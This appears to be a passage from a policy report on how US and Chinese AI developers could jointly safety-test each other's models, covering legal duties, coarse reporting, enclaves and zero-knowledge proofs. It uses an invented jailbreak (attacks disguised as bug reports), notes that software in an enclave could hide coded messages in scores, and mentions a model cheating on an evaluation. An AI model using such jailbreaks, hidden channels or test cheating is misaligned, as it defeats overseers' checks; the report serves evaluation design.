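| A jailbreak that works only on the American host's model | No 48-hour duty, but the ministry may expect to hear of it |
| A jailbreak that also works on their own company's model | Their company must report the flaw in its own model within 48 hours |
| A flaw in ordinary software, which the host's model discovered during a hacking test | If their company makes that software, it must report the flaw, whatever the status of AI models |

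A jailbreak that works on both models would be among the most useful findings of a joint test, and it might reach the Chinese government before the American host has fixed anything. The last case doesn't depend on the unsettled question, and it will become more common as models get better at finding real flaws.

The rules also forbid anyone to give unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organizations or individuals, except the maker of the product. If a model is a network product, a Chinese host could break the law by showing American visitors the details of unfixed jailbreaks in its own model. The host might avoid this by publishing the flaw once it had a fix, but then it couldn't discuss the flaw with the testers while they were still trying to understand it.

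Even if the vulnerability rules don't cover AI models, the models are subject to other reporting rules in China. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of the country's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

China has a rule much like the American one on deemed exports. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers Chinese companies and citizens who provide controlled items to foreign organizations or individuals. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies need a licence to export. In August 2020, the commerce ministry added interactive AI interfaces and algorithms that recommend content to individual users. Many people took this as a move to stop ByteDance from selling TikTok without Beijing's approval. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the ministry is also adding 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list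 that requires registration before export. These controls are unlikely to cover a test score, but they could well cover a Chinese host's scaffold or an explanation of its training method.

### From the testers to their government

A host should expect the visiting testers' government to be able to get their findings. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a promise to an American company would not excuse a Chinese company from that duty. The OpenAI contract terms allow for this by permitting disclosures that the law requires.

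American testers have no general duty to tell their government about faults in a Chinese model, but they might do so anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic both work with CAISI, and an official could ask them. METR, which could seem more neutral, belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency, works with AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office, according to its *Featured Research*. METR names five companies as past partners in risk assessment, none of them Chinese.

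The host therefore can't rely on forbidding visitors to tell their governments what they find. It can ask them to give notice if an authority demands a finding, though Chinese or American secrecy orders may forbid that. It can also withhold the most sensitive details until it has repaired the fault. A company that must report a jailbreak to its government within two days will give it much less useful information if the host has already fixed its own model. Most faults in a model's training, however, take longer than a weekend to repair.

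The two companies could ask for rulings before they start. The US Commerce Department gives written advice on how its regulations apply to a proposed export, and the Chinese company could put the question about jailbreaks to the industry ministry. By asking, either company would reveal to a government that the test was coming and roughly what it would cover.

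## Sharing findings in less detail

A host that can't keep a finding from the visitors' government can still limit how much detail the finding contains. Suppose the invented test checks the host's safeguards. Its 400 tasks are harmful requests that the model should refuse, with 80 in each of five domains: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons, explosives and fraud. The model always refuses all but 20 hacking requests, in which the tester presents an attack as a bug report about his own software. It helps with each of those 20 in 7 of 10 attempts, for a total of 140 failures in 4,000 attempts, all from one weakness.

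The testers' report goes to the host, to their own company and to a third party, such as an evaluator both sides trust. The host has kept its logs but doesn't know which ones matter. Suppose also that the testers tell their colleagues nothing beyond the report, which is hard to guarantee.

### One fault at seven levels of detail

With full transcripts, the host can read the 140 conversations in which attacks on its model succeeded, train the model on them, and rerun the prompts to check whether the fix worked. A third party can regrade every answer. But the transcripts also give the visitors' company a jailbreak that may also work on other models, some working attack code, and 200 million tokens of possible training data.

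Redacted transcripts leave out the dangerous passages. The testers might cut the attack code and the model's reasoning but keep their own prompts and the point at which the model stopped refusing. The host can look up the missing passages in its logs. A third party can see what the testers asked but can't check whether the code would have worked. The visitors' company still gets the jailbreak, because the prompts remain. Redaction is also slow. Reading a 50,000-token transcript, or about 37,500 words, takes about two and a half hours, so the 140 failures alone would take about 350 hours.

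One sentence could describe the method: the model helps with attacks if the user presents them as bug reports. The host can write hundreds of new requests of that kind and train the model to refuse them, which is probably a better fix than training on 140 old ones. A third party with access to the model can try the method itself. The visitors' company has no text to train on but can check its own products for the same weakness. Until both companies have fixed it, anyone who obtains the sentence can use it against either model.

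Per-task scores are a list of 400 numbers, here 20 sevens and 380 zeros. The host can look up the 20 tasks that scored seven in its logs, and an engineer who read a few of those transcripts would probably see what they have in common. A third party with the task list and access to the model can rerun the tasks and compare the scores. The visitors' company probably has the task list too, because its staff wrote it, so the scores would reveal the method almost as clearly as a description. The testers can prevent this by shuffling the scores before sending them to their company.

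Banded scores put each domain into a range, such as under 5 per cent, 5 to 25, 25 to 60, or over 60. The model helped in 140 of 800 hacking attempts, or 17.5 per cent, which puts hacking in the second band. The other domains fall in the lowest. The host knows to search the hacking transcripts, but reading all 800 would take 2,000 hours, and it would give most of that work to another model. A third party can check the result only by running its own hacking test and seeing whether the score falls in the same band. The visitors' company learns that the host's safeguards are weakest against hackers.

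Whether the model passes depends on how the two sides define the threshold. If the model may help in no more than 5 per cent of attempts in any one domain, it fails, and the host can search 10,000 hours of transcripts for the reason. If the limit applies to all 4,000 attempts together, the model passes at 3.5 per cent and the host never learns of the fault. A third party would have to repeat the whole test to check either result. The visitors' company learns whether the model met the standard.

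In a bare notice, the testers report only that they found a safety problem. The host can delay the release and investigate, but it doesn't know whether to look for a jailbreak, a leak of private data or a model that hides its reasoning. A third party has nothing to check. The visitors' company learns little about the host's model, since every model has faults.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A message that can take *N* different forms carries at most log₂ *N* bits, which sets a limit on what each kind of finding can contain:

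| What the testers send | Calculation | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 200 million tokens × log₂ 100,000 | 3.3 billion bits |
| Success counts for each task | 400 × log₂ 11 | about 1,400 bits |
| One-sentence description of the method | about 15 tokens × log₂ 100,000 | about 250 bits |
| The same success counts, shuffled | log₂ of the number of possible sorted lists | about 65 bits |
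| Five domains in four bands | 5 × log₂ 4 | 10 bits |
| Pass or fail on one threshold | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |

Each task has 11 possible counts, from 0 to 10 successes. The transcript figure is based on a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and is far too high for real text, which is much more predictable. But even at one bit per token, the transcripts would contain 200 million bits, about 145,000 times as much as the per-task counts.

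The table is a good guide to the risk of distillation, because distillation needs a lot of text. The per-task counts would fit into 173 bytes, about two lines of text, which is too little to train a useful model.

The number of bits in a finding is a poor guide to the risk of sharing it. The sentence about bug reports contains less than a fifth as many bits as the list of scores, but it's the only one of the two that a stranger could use to get past the safeguards.

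The most valuable finding in a joint test may be a single yes-or-no answer. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the host's model can break into its power companies, and that an attack will follow if it can. Protecting the companies would cost $100 million and an attack would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, so protection isn't worth the money. If a returning tester reports whether the model has crossed a critical threshold for hacking, the government can spend the $100 million only when the answer is yes. That costs it $5 million on average, so the answer is worth $45 million. By the usual measure, the answer contains less than a third of a bit of information, because the government could already guess it with 95 per cent confidence.

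The numbers are invented, but short messages do have such effects. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, calls the announcement the turning point in the movement to restart talks between the US and Chinese governments. AISI published detailed scores the same month, but the news that influenced the governments could probably be stated in one sentence.

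Sharing less detail therefore prevents some leaks much better than others. Distillation is no longer a concern if the testers send no transcripts. Transfer of methods stops once they also leave out the description and any scores that a reader can match to tasks. Even a pass-or-fail result reveals the model's capabilities.

### Low-detail answers add up

Limiting detail does little to protect findings if the visitors can keep asking questions. If they can choose each threshold after seeing the last answer, seven pass-or-fail answers are enough to determine a score to within one percentage point. If they can choose which tasks each answer covers, nine answers are enough to find a single failing task among 400.

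Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions, has the same problem. Contestants submit answers to questions, and a public leaderboard shows their scores while the organiser keeps the correct answers hidden. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests with yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps every set that scored better than half, and takes the majority answer to each question. The combined answers score well on the leaderboard, although the contestant knows nothing about the subject. The false advantage grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

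Rounding the scores doesn't reliably prevent this. The attack works as long as each score is accurate to within 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of hidden answers. With 4,000 hidden answers, that margin is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle's rounding was much finer, to a thousandth of a point.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, releases a new score only if it beats the best released score by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Suppose a host tests six successive versions of its model on the same hacking tasks and reports to a rival with a margin of 10 points:

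| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score (%) | 31 | 36 | 34 | 41 | 38 | 52 |
| Rounded to the nearest ten | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Ladder | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Rounding reveals that the third version was worse than the second, while the Ladder hides it. The difference grows over a long series. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is η, everything the Ladder releases in *t* rounds fits into

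(1/η + 2) × log₂(4*t*/η) bits.

With a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the formula gives about 184 bits, while rounding each score to the nearest ten points could release nearly 3,500 bits. For six reports the formula hardly matters, since six rounded scores can't carry more than 21 bits.

The margin matters more than the rounding because it controls how often a new score is released. Blum and Hardt also built a version that reports nearly exact scores, but only when the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. On 1,785 submissions from 200 Kaggle teams, this version gave nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own system, and the differences in the top ten were not statistically significant.

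The Ladder is designed to keep leaderboards accurate, but a safety test needs more than that because the mechanism reports changes in only one direction. If a host used it to track the share of harmful requests its model refuses, it would report every large improvement and never a decline. The host should instead track the share of harmful requests the model helps with, so that the mechanism reports a rise. Even then, the rival wouldn't learn when the host had fixed the fault.

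Several visitors can also pool their answers. *The Ladder* points out that a separate record for each team is safe only if nobody holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If five Chinese companies tested the same American model, the host should assume they share answers and keep one record for all five.

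### An agreed resolution

Rivals have previously negotiated how detailed their findings could be. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, limited the ground resolution of the sensors on its observation flights, meaning the smallest distance between two objects at which an observer can still tell them apart (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002). Resolution could be no finer than 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar. Bucknall and colleagues use the treaty as an analogy for checks that stay within agreed limits.

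The treaty also set a minimum for sensor quality. If the observed country supplied the aircraft, it normally had to install sensors of the best permitted quality, so it couldn't satisfy the treaty with blurred pictures. Every member could take part in certifying the sensors. The observed country also had to provide a calibration target near the airfield, and either side could ask the aircraft to fly over it. According to *When better resolution is not good the treaty on open skies* (1996), a US Air Force conference paper, engineers worked hard to achieve exactly the permitted resolution in changing weather and flight conditions.

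Other rules limited repeated observation. Unless both sides agreed otherwise, an aircraft could not circle a point or cross its own path at the same place more than once. No country could make more than half of the flights that another had to accept.

But the observers could fly anywhere. The host could propose route changes for weather or safety but couldn't close any area, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the research arm of the US Congress. The host also had 72 hours' notice, enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise.

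A similar bargain for AI would be to test every domain but share only banded scores. The host could not hide its worst results, but the visitors would not see them in detail. To calibrate the bands, both sides could first run the test on an open-weight model and check that they reached the same result.

The comparison is imperfect because engineers can measure 30 centimetres, but nobody has a unit for how much a finding reveals, and the bit count is a poor substitute. An agreement would therefore have to list the kinds of statement it permits. The great powers also gave up little secrecy under Open Skies, because the United States and Russia already had sophisticated observation satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* notes that the flights let countries without satellites take part. American and Chinese developers have no comparable way to observe each other's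 unreleased models, so each side would be showing the other something new.

Agreed limits can also go out of date. Commercial satellites eventually offered 25-centimetre pictures, sharper than the treaty allowed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Treaty on Open Skies* (2017). AI bands would go out of date much faster. If models keep improving at the pace AISI has measured, a hacking test that separates strong models from weak ones in January may put them all in the top band by December.

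Limits on where planes could fly caused more trouble for the Open Skies Treaty than limits on image resolution did. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, over Chechnya and near its border with Georgia. The United States gave these restrictions as its main reason for withdrawing in November 2020, and Russia announced two months later that it would leave too. A host that closed one domain of testing to its visitors, even for a good reason, could expect a similar reaction.

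### What coarse findings cost

Scientists outside the test can't reproduce a result reported only as a band or a pass mark. They need the tasks, prompts and marking rules, which the two companies would be trying to keep private. A trusted third party can solve part of this problem by storing the full record. On the last day, the testers could give both companies a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a dispute arose later, the third party could open the record and both companies could use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

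A hash can reveal a short finding. If a finding places each of five domains in one of four bands, there are only 1,024 possible results, so a rival could hash every one and look for the match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this.

Less detailed findings are also easier to fake. Visitors who wanted to delay a competitor's launch could report a fault that doesn't exist. If they had to describe the method, the host could try it and expose them within an hour, but if they only had to say that they found a fault, the host might search for weeks. Visitors could also find a real fault, report a pass and keep the method for their own government. The host can partly protect itself against this by reading its logs, but the less detail it expects in the report, the less likely it is to notice an omission.

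Governments that exchange such notices would have the same difficulty. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the planned dialogue and incident channel as voluntary, with no enforcement or verification. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. An official in Washington who received a one-line warning from Beijing might have no domestic reports to compare it with.

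The hardest problem to fix is that two sides can agree on a result but interpret it differently. In the invented test, a strict marker who counts only working attack code finds 140 failures. A marker who also counts advice on where to attack might find 260, which is 32.5 per cent of the hacking attempts and puts the model in a higher band. A real example is METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how METR counted cheating.

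Americans and Chinese may mean different things by a safeguard failure. Guest and Williams note that the Chinese government requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and that few Americans would call it misuse to get a model to break that rule. The word "incident" is also unclear. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the agreed text defines it, and whether it covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

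The two companies could avoid much of this by marking the same 50 sample transcripts before the test and discussing any they mark differently. The transcripts could come from an open-weight model, so neither company would reveal anything about its own model.

### Who wants to share what

Many people who want the two countries to cooperate would have them share much less than transcripts. They disagree about whether the countries should share any technical material.

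RAND would leave it out. The topics it considers safer include risk management, incident reporting, "red lines" (thresholds at which a model's abilities or behaviour call for more concern) and lessons from running a safety institute. Apart from the risk of leaks, better safety technology can encourage a rival to take more risks. American officials decided not to share nuclear launch controls with Pakistan because they feared that safer weapons might lead it to keep them at higher readiness. RAND accepts that some non-technical topics could have the same effect.

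Under this approach, the visitors could report that the host's model had crossed an agreed red line, but not how. That removes most of the joint test's value for fixing the model. It also keeps less secret than it might seem to, because a crossed red line is the kind of yes-or-no finding that rivals value most.

Guest and Williams would also share some technical methods, provided they do little to make models more useful. They suggest ways to stop AI systems from causing harm when they interact, to discourage them from seeking power, and to detect unusual behaviour. They also mention filters that block requests likely to produce harmful answers. For the bug-report jailbreak, the visitors could offer a filter that catches disguised attacks, although an engineer who studied it could probably work out the jailbreak. Their approach leaves out detailed tests of offensive abilities, which matter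 most if the main fear is that criminals will use a model to attack both countries.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the United States and China to exchange testing protocols, red-teaming techniques and measures to reduce risk, including for hacking and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In their earlier *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), they suggested sharing the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical weapons. Their reason is that a risk evaluation found that the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to favor a similar exchange. Before the Shenzhen summit, he said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release.

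This approach accepts the risk of proliferation that Guest and Williams try to avoid. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese access to American models should not be on the agenda, and they don't want either side's actions to depend on the other's. So although each country would learn how the other tests, it couldn't try those methods on the other's unreleased models, and neither would have to report its own results.

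The three proposals concern government talks or unofficial dialogues, not joint tests, but a joint test could combine them. The companies could agree on methods beforehand, as MacCarthy and Schonander suggest, using only public models. They could then report results from the unreleased model as bands or thresholds, as RAND's red lines would allow.

### Choosing the level of detail

The level of detail should depend on what the recipient needs to do with the finding. The host already has the transcripts, and it should also get the method because it has to repair its model. The visitors' company needs the method only if its own models have the same weakness, which the testers could check by trying the jailbreak on their company's public model before they write their report. If it works, their company gets the description; otherwise it gets the band. A threshold is usually enough for governments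 deciding whether to worry, provided they know how the testers defined it.

The visitors can also receive more detail over time. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Similarly, the visitors could take home a band on the last day and the method once the host has repaired the model, or after an agreed period if it hasn't. Without a deadline, the host could keep withholding the method by saying the repair wasn't finished. A delay doesn't help much with a capability score, though, since the rival values it most when it's new.

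The two sides should fix the thresholds, marking rules and reporting dates before the test. If they send notices only when something goes wrong, each notice reveals that something has happened and roughly when. A report on the first of every month, even when there is no change, reveals less. They should also agree on how many questions the visitors may ask after the test, counting questions from all visiting companies together.

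Sharing findings in less detail can't hide from a rival whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold if the rival has tested for it. A host that must keep its model's hacking ability secret from a rival should leave that ability out of the test, however the findings are reported. It can still let the visitors test whether the model refuses to hack. A refusal reveals almost nothing about what the model could have done, but every failure to refuse reveals some of its ability.

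## Testing without seeing the model or keeping its outputs

A short report protects the host only if the testers don't share what it leaves out. The two companies could instead limit what the testers see or what they can take out of the building.

### The host runs the tests

In the simplest arrangement, the visitors send the host their tasks and scoring code, and the host runs them and returns the results. The visitors never access the model directly or collect transcripts, and they can't time its answers or slip in requests unrelated to safety.

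The testers have to give the host their whole test, and the host may train on it, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models. If a test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, training on those requests will make the model look safer than it is. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside testing protect both sides' privacy too little, and the evaluators' least.

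The visitors also have to trust the host's results. If the host tested a weaker model or left out the worst runs, the visitors could not tell from its file of scores.

### A room that nothing leaves

The visitors could instead work at the host's site, on the host's machines. They would read every transcript, including the reasoning, and adapt their prompts as they went. They could not bring phones or take away files, and the host would check any notes before they left. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions outside scrutiny that required a secure facility or tight limits on questions, and argues that routine scrutiny needs a method that scales better.

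A controlled room is a good defence against distillation. A tester who memorised 1,000 tokens on each of 15 working days would take home 15,000 tokens, less than a third of one transcript in the invented test. The room does little to protect methods, because a tester can easily remember, for example, that the model helps with attacks disguised as bug reports. It also doesn't solve the legal problem, since American export rules can treat reading a document as receiving it.

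The testers' time in the room is also limited. Ten testers working eight hours a day for 15 days have 1,200 hours, enough to read about 480 of the 4,000 transcripts, so they would need software to choose which ones. The host could install something like Transect, an open-source tool from UK AISI that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely.

### A device that shows only yes or no

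Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when a country promises to dismantle a warhead. They have to confirm that the object in the container is real without learning its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement, processes it internally and shows only yes or no. The American TRIS system compares an object's radiation with that of a template, an object already accepted as genuine. The comparison needs only 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020).

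Neither side trusts the other to build the inspection device. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that inspectors could use it to steal the secret data, or the owner could rig it to pass a fake warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard to certify. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, describes a detector built around the 6502, a 1970s processor whose designers are unlikely to have planted a backdoor for a use they never imagined.

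*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret. In an example with invented numbers, a beam of neutrons leaves 1,200 marks on a detector at one spot behind a genuine warhead. The host has secretly preloaded that spot with 3,800 marks, so the total is 5,000. The host preloads every other spot to reach the same total, so the inspector sees 5,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design.

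The host prepares one detector for the template and one for the object under test, and the inspector decides at random which detector goes with which object. If the test object is a fake that lets 2,000 neutrons through, the host has to preload its detector with 3,000 marks to reach 5,000. If the inspector then swaps the detectors, the totals are 5,800 for the fake and 4,200 for the template, which exposes the fraud. A cheating host escapes detection half the time in a single round, and about 3 per cent of the time over five rounds. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

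The experiment in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) confirmed key parts of the method without recording data about the objects. Chinese physicists also work on warhead verification. Yan, from China's nuclear weapons academy, and Glaser, from Princeton, reviewed the main inspection systems together in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) cites a recent zero-knowledge protocol from the China Institute of Atomic Energy. This fits Bucknall and colleagues' view that verification is one of the safer subjects for rivals to study together.

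### A sealed computer

A secure enclave does for a computer roughly what an information barrier does for a detector. It encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine one. Under the protocol that Trask and colleagues describe, a joint test would go like this:

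1. One company rents a machine with an enclave and loads software that both have agreed on. Renting the machine gives that company no special power except to switch it off.
2. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the results. This is attestation. Each company compares the hashes with the values it expects, which it can work out by building the software from its public source code. If any hash differs, the company sends nothing.
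3. The host sends its weights and the code that runs them, and the visitors send their tasks and scoring code, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. Each company has to approve the other's code. A company may black out parts of its own code if a program confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays, and none that could send data out.
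4. The enclave runs the test and sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients.
5. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, so nobody can read whatever remains.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried an early version in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. In place of their secrets, they used GPT-2, which is a small open model, and five questions from a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including only 71 seconds of machine time. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

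The first test with real secrets followed in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. AVERI's test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that enclaves slow such a chip by less than 5 per cent, and they regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

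OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could not see the prompts or responses. Trask and colleagues are more cautious, noting that Google's code included proprietary parts that would have taken the team a great deal of work to replace, so AVERI agreed to a test in which it could not inspect everything. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation.

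An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker don't conspire against them, but here Google owned both the cloud and the model. AVERI could accept that, but a Chinese team probably couldn't accept it from an American host, and Americans would have the same objection to testing Qwen on Alibaba's cloud.

AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's answers and marked them. The pilot kept Google's weights private but not the model's answers, so the same arrangement would not prevent distillation. To prevent it, the two sides would need a program inside the enclave that marks the answers and releases only the scores.

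As with a test on neutral premises, testers can roughly infer the model's size from the choice of machine. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite probably has no more than 160 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro would need at least 10 H100s. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves spread over many machines as their next milestone. In 2024, the OpenMined team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model.

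Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The full-precision model on an ordinary graphics chip ran at 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. At those rates, the invented test's 200 million tokens would take one enclave machine 3.4 years and cost $11,600, compared with 11 days and $240 on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with graphics chips to cut the cost to about five times that of an ordinary graphics chip.

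### Proof without a sealed machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets the host run the test on its own machines and still convince the visitors that the result is correct. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated this for test results on a sample of real models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. In a joint test, the host would first publish a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. As in warhead inspection, the visitors would choose their questions only after the host had committed. The host would then return the result with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

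In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate that proving one result takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The visitors can check the proof in under half a second. In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) report that an earlier system took almost 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. The 131-second and 15-minute figures aren't strictly comparable, because Liang and colleagues added up timings for the main parts of the calculation, on synthetic data, instead of timing a complete proof.

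Their estimates are for texts of 512 tokens, while each run in the invented test has 50,000. The largest part of the work grows with the square of the length, so it would be about 9,500 times as large for a run 98 times as long. The commitment is more manageable, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, it would take about two and a half days and be needed once per version.

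The proof also certifies only a narrow fact, such as the probability the model assigns to a text the visitors chose. That is enough to check for one particular harmful answer, but not to test a model that spends hours breaking into a network. The method reveals the visitors' questions to the host and the model's architecture to the visitors. Gong and colleagues add that a valid proof doesn't show that a model of the declared size did the computation.

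### Why a model is harder to inspect than a warhead

Warhead inspectors who use a template want to know whether two objects match, so they know in advance what to measure. Red-teamers want to know the worst thing a model can do, and they have no template for that. A sealed test will not include an attack disguised as a bug report unless someone thinks of it first.

A blind test therefore tends to understate a model's danger. The compressed Llama model in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test. The full-precision version scored 58.9 on a graphics chip, and the published score, with five worked examples in the prompt, is 66.7. About half of the 15-point shortfall came from fitting the model into the enclave and half from the plainer prompt. Testers who received only the enclave score would not know that the model could do better.

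Testers discover that a score is misleading by reading transcripts, as OpenAI did with ARC Prize's scaffold and METR did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

The visitors could put a second model in the enclave to read the transcripts and revise the prompts. This might recover much of the loss without showing anyone the text, but the second model would follow instructions written before the test, and the visitors would never learn what it had missed. They could also refine their methods on the host's latest public model, where they can read everything, and then run them sealed on the unreleased one, though elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models.

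Software that reads transcripts inside the enclave could also hide part of what it reads in the agreed output. The success counts for 400 tasks could encode several one-sentence descriptions of a jailbreak. Checking blacked-out code against a list of permitted operations stops it from sending data out directly, but can't distinguish a genuine score from a coded message. Limiting the output to five banded scores leaves almost no room to hide anything.

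### Chips, keys and substituted models

American companies made the enclave hardware in all these pilots. Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing keys could forge an attestation, so a Chinese company would have to believe that the US government had no access to those keys. Glaser's solution doesn't help here because a 1970s processor can compare 16 numbers but can't run a language model.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the same test on enclaves from several makers, say one American and one Chinese, so that each party could rely on the attestation it trusts. This would make the results more credible but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in either enclave could expose them. The host risks its weights while the visitors risk only their test, so the host would probably insist on hardware it trusts. The visitors would then have to worry about forged results.

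Researchers have broken into enclaves without the keys by watching side channels, such as timing, and by manipulating memory. Visitors who receive only final scores can't time individual answers, but they can see how long the whole test took. If they also know how many tokens it used, they can work out the model's average speed. The host can hide the duration by releasing the results at a fixed time.

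Attestation identifies the model that ran, but doesn't show that the host will release that model. Warhead inspectors have the same problem. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every template measurement depends on the template being authentic. If a Chinese developer later publishes the weights it tested, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the attested one. For closed models, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the public service also run in an enclave, which would stop if the model's hash didn't match the audited one. To do this, a large American company would have to rebuild much of its service. Neither check would catch a host that had trained the real model to fail the test.

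### Which leaks each arrangement closes

| Arrangement | Methods | Evidence of capability | Architecture | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host runs the tests | Host's stay private, visitors' don't | Agreed results only | Closed | Closed |
| Controlled room | Open, because people remember | Open | Partly closed, if the host withholds probabilities and blurs timing | Nearly closed |
| Enclave that releases only scores | Nearly closed for both sides, if the output is small | Agreed results only | Partly closed, since code review and the choice of machine give hints | Closed |
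| Enclave whose answers the testers read | Host learns little, visitors learn which attacks work | Open | Partly closed | Open |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Host sees the questions | Agreed result only | Open | Closed |

The two companies could use both a controlled room and an enclave. Testers can search properly for faults in the room, but they will remember what they find. An enclave retains nothing, though it can't be used to search for new faults. The testers would therefore look for faults in the room, with full transcripts. A third party would then write new tasks of the same kind as those that exposed a fault, keep them private, and run them in an enclave against each later version of the model, releasing one banded score per domain.

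Those private tasks would give the enclave something close to a template. The host couldn't train on them because it would never see them, and the visitors would learn whether a fault had returned without making another trip. The visitors would still need to go back to the room after any major change to the model, because the tasks would only catch known kinds of fault.
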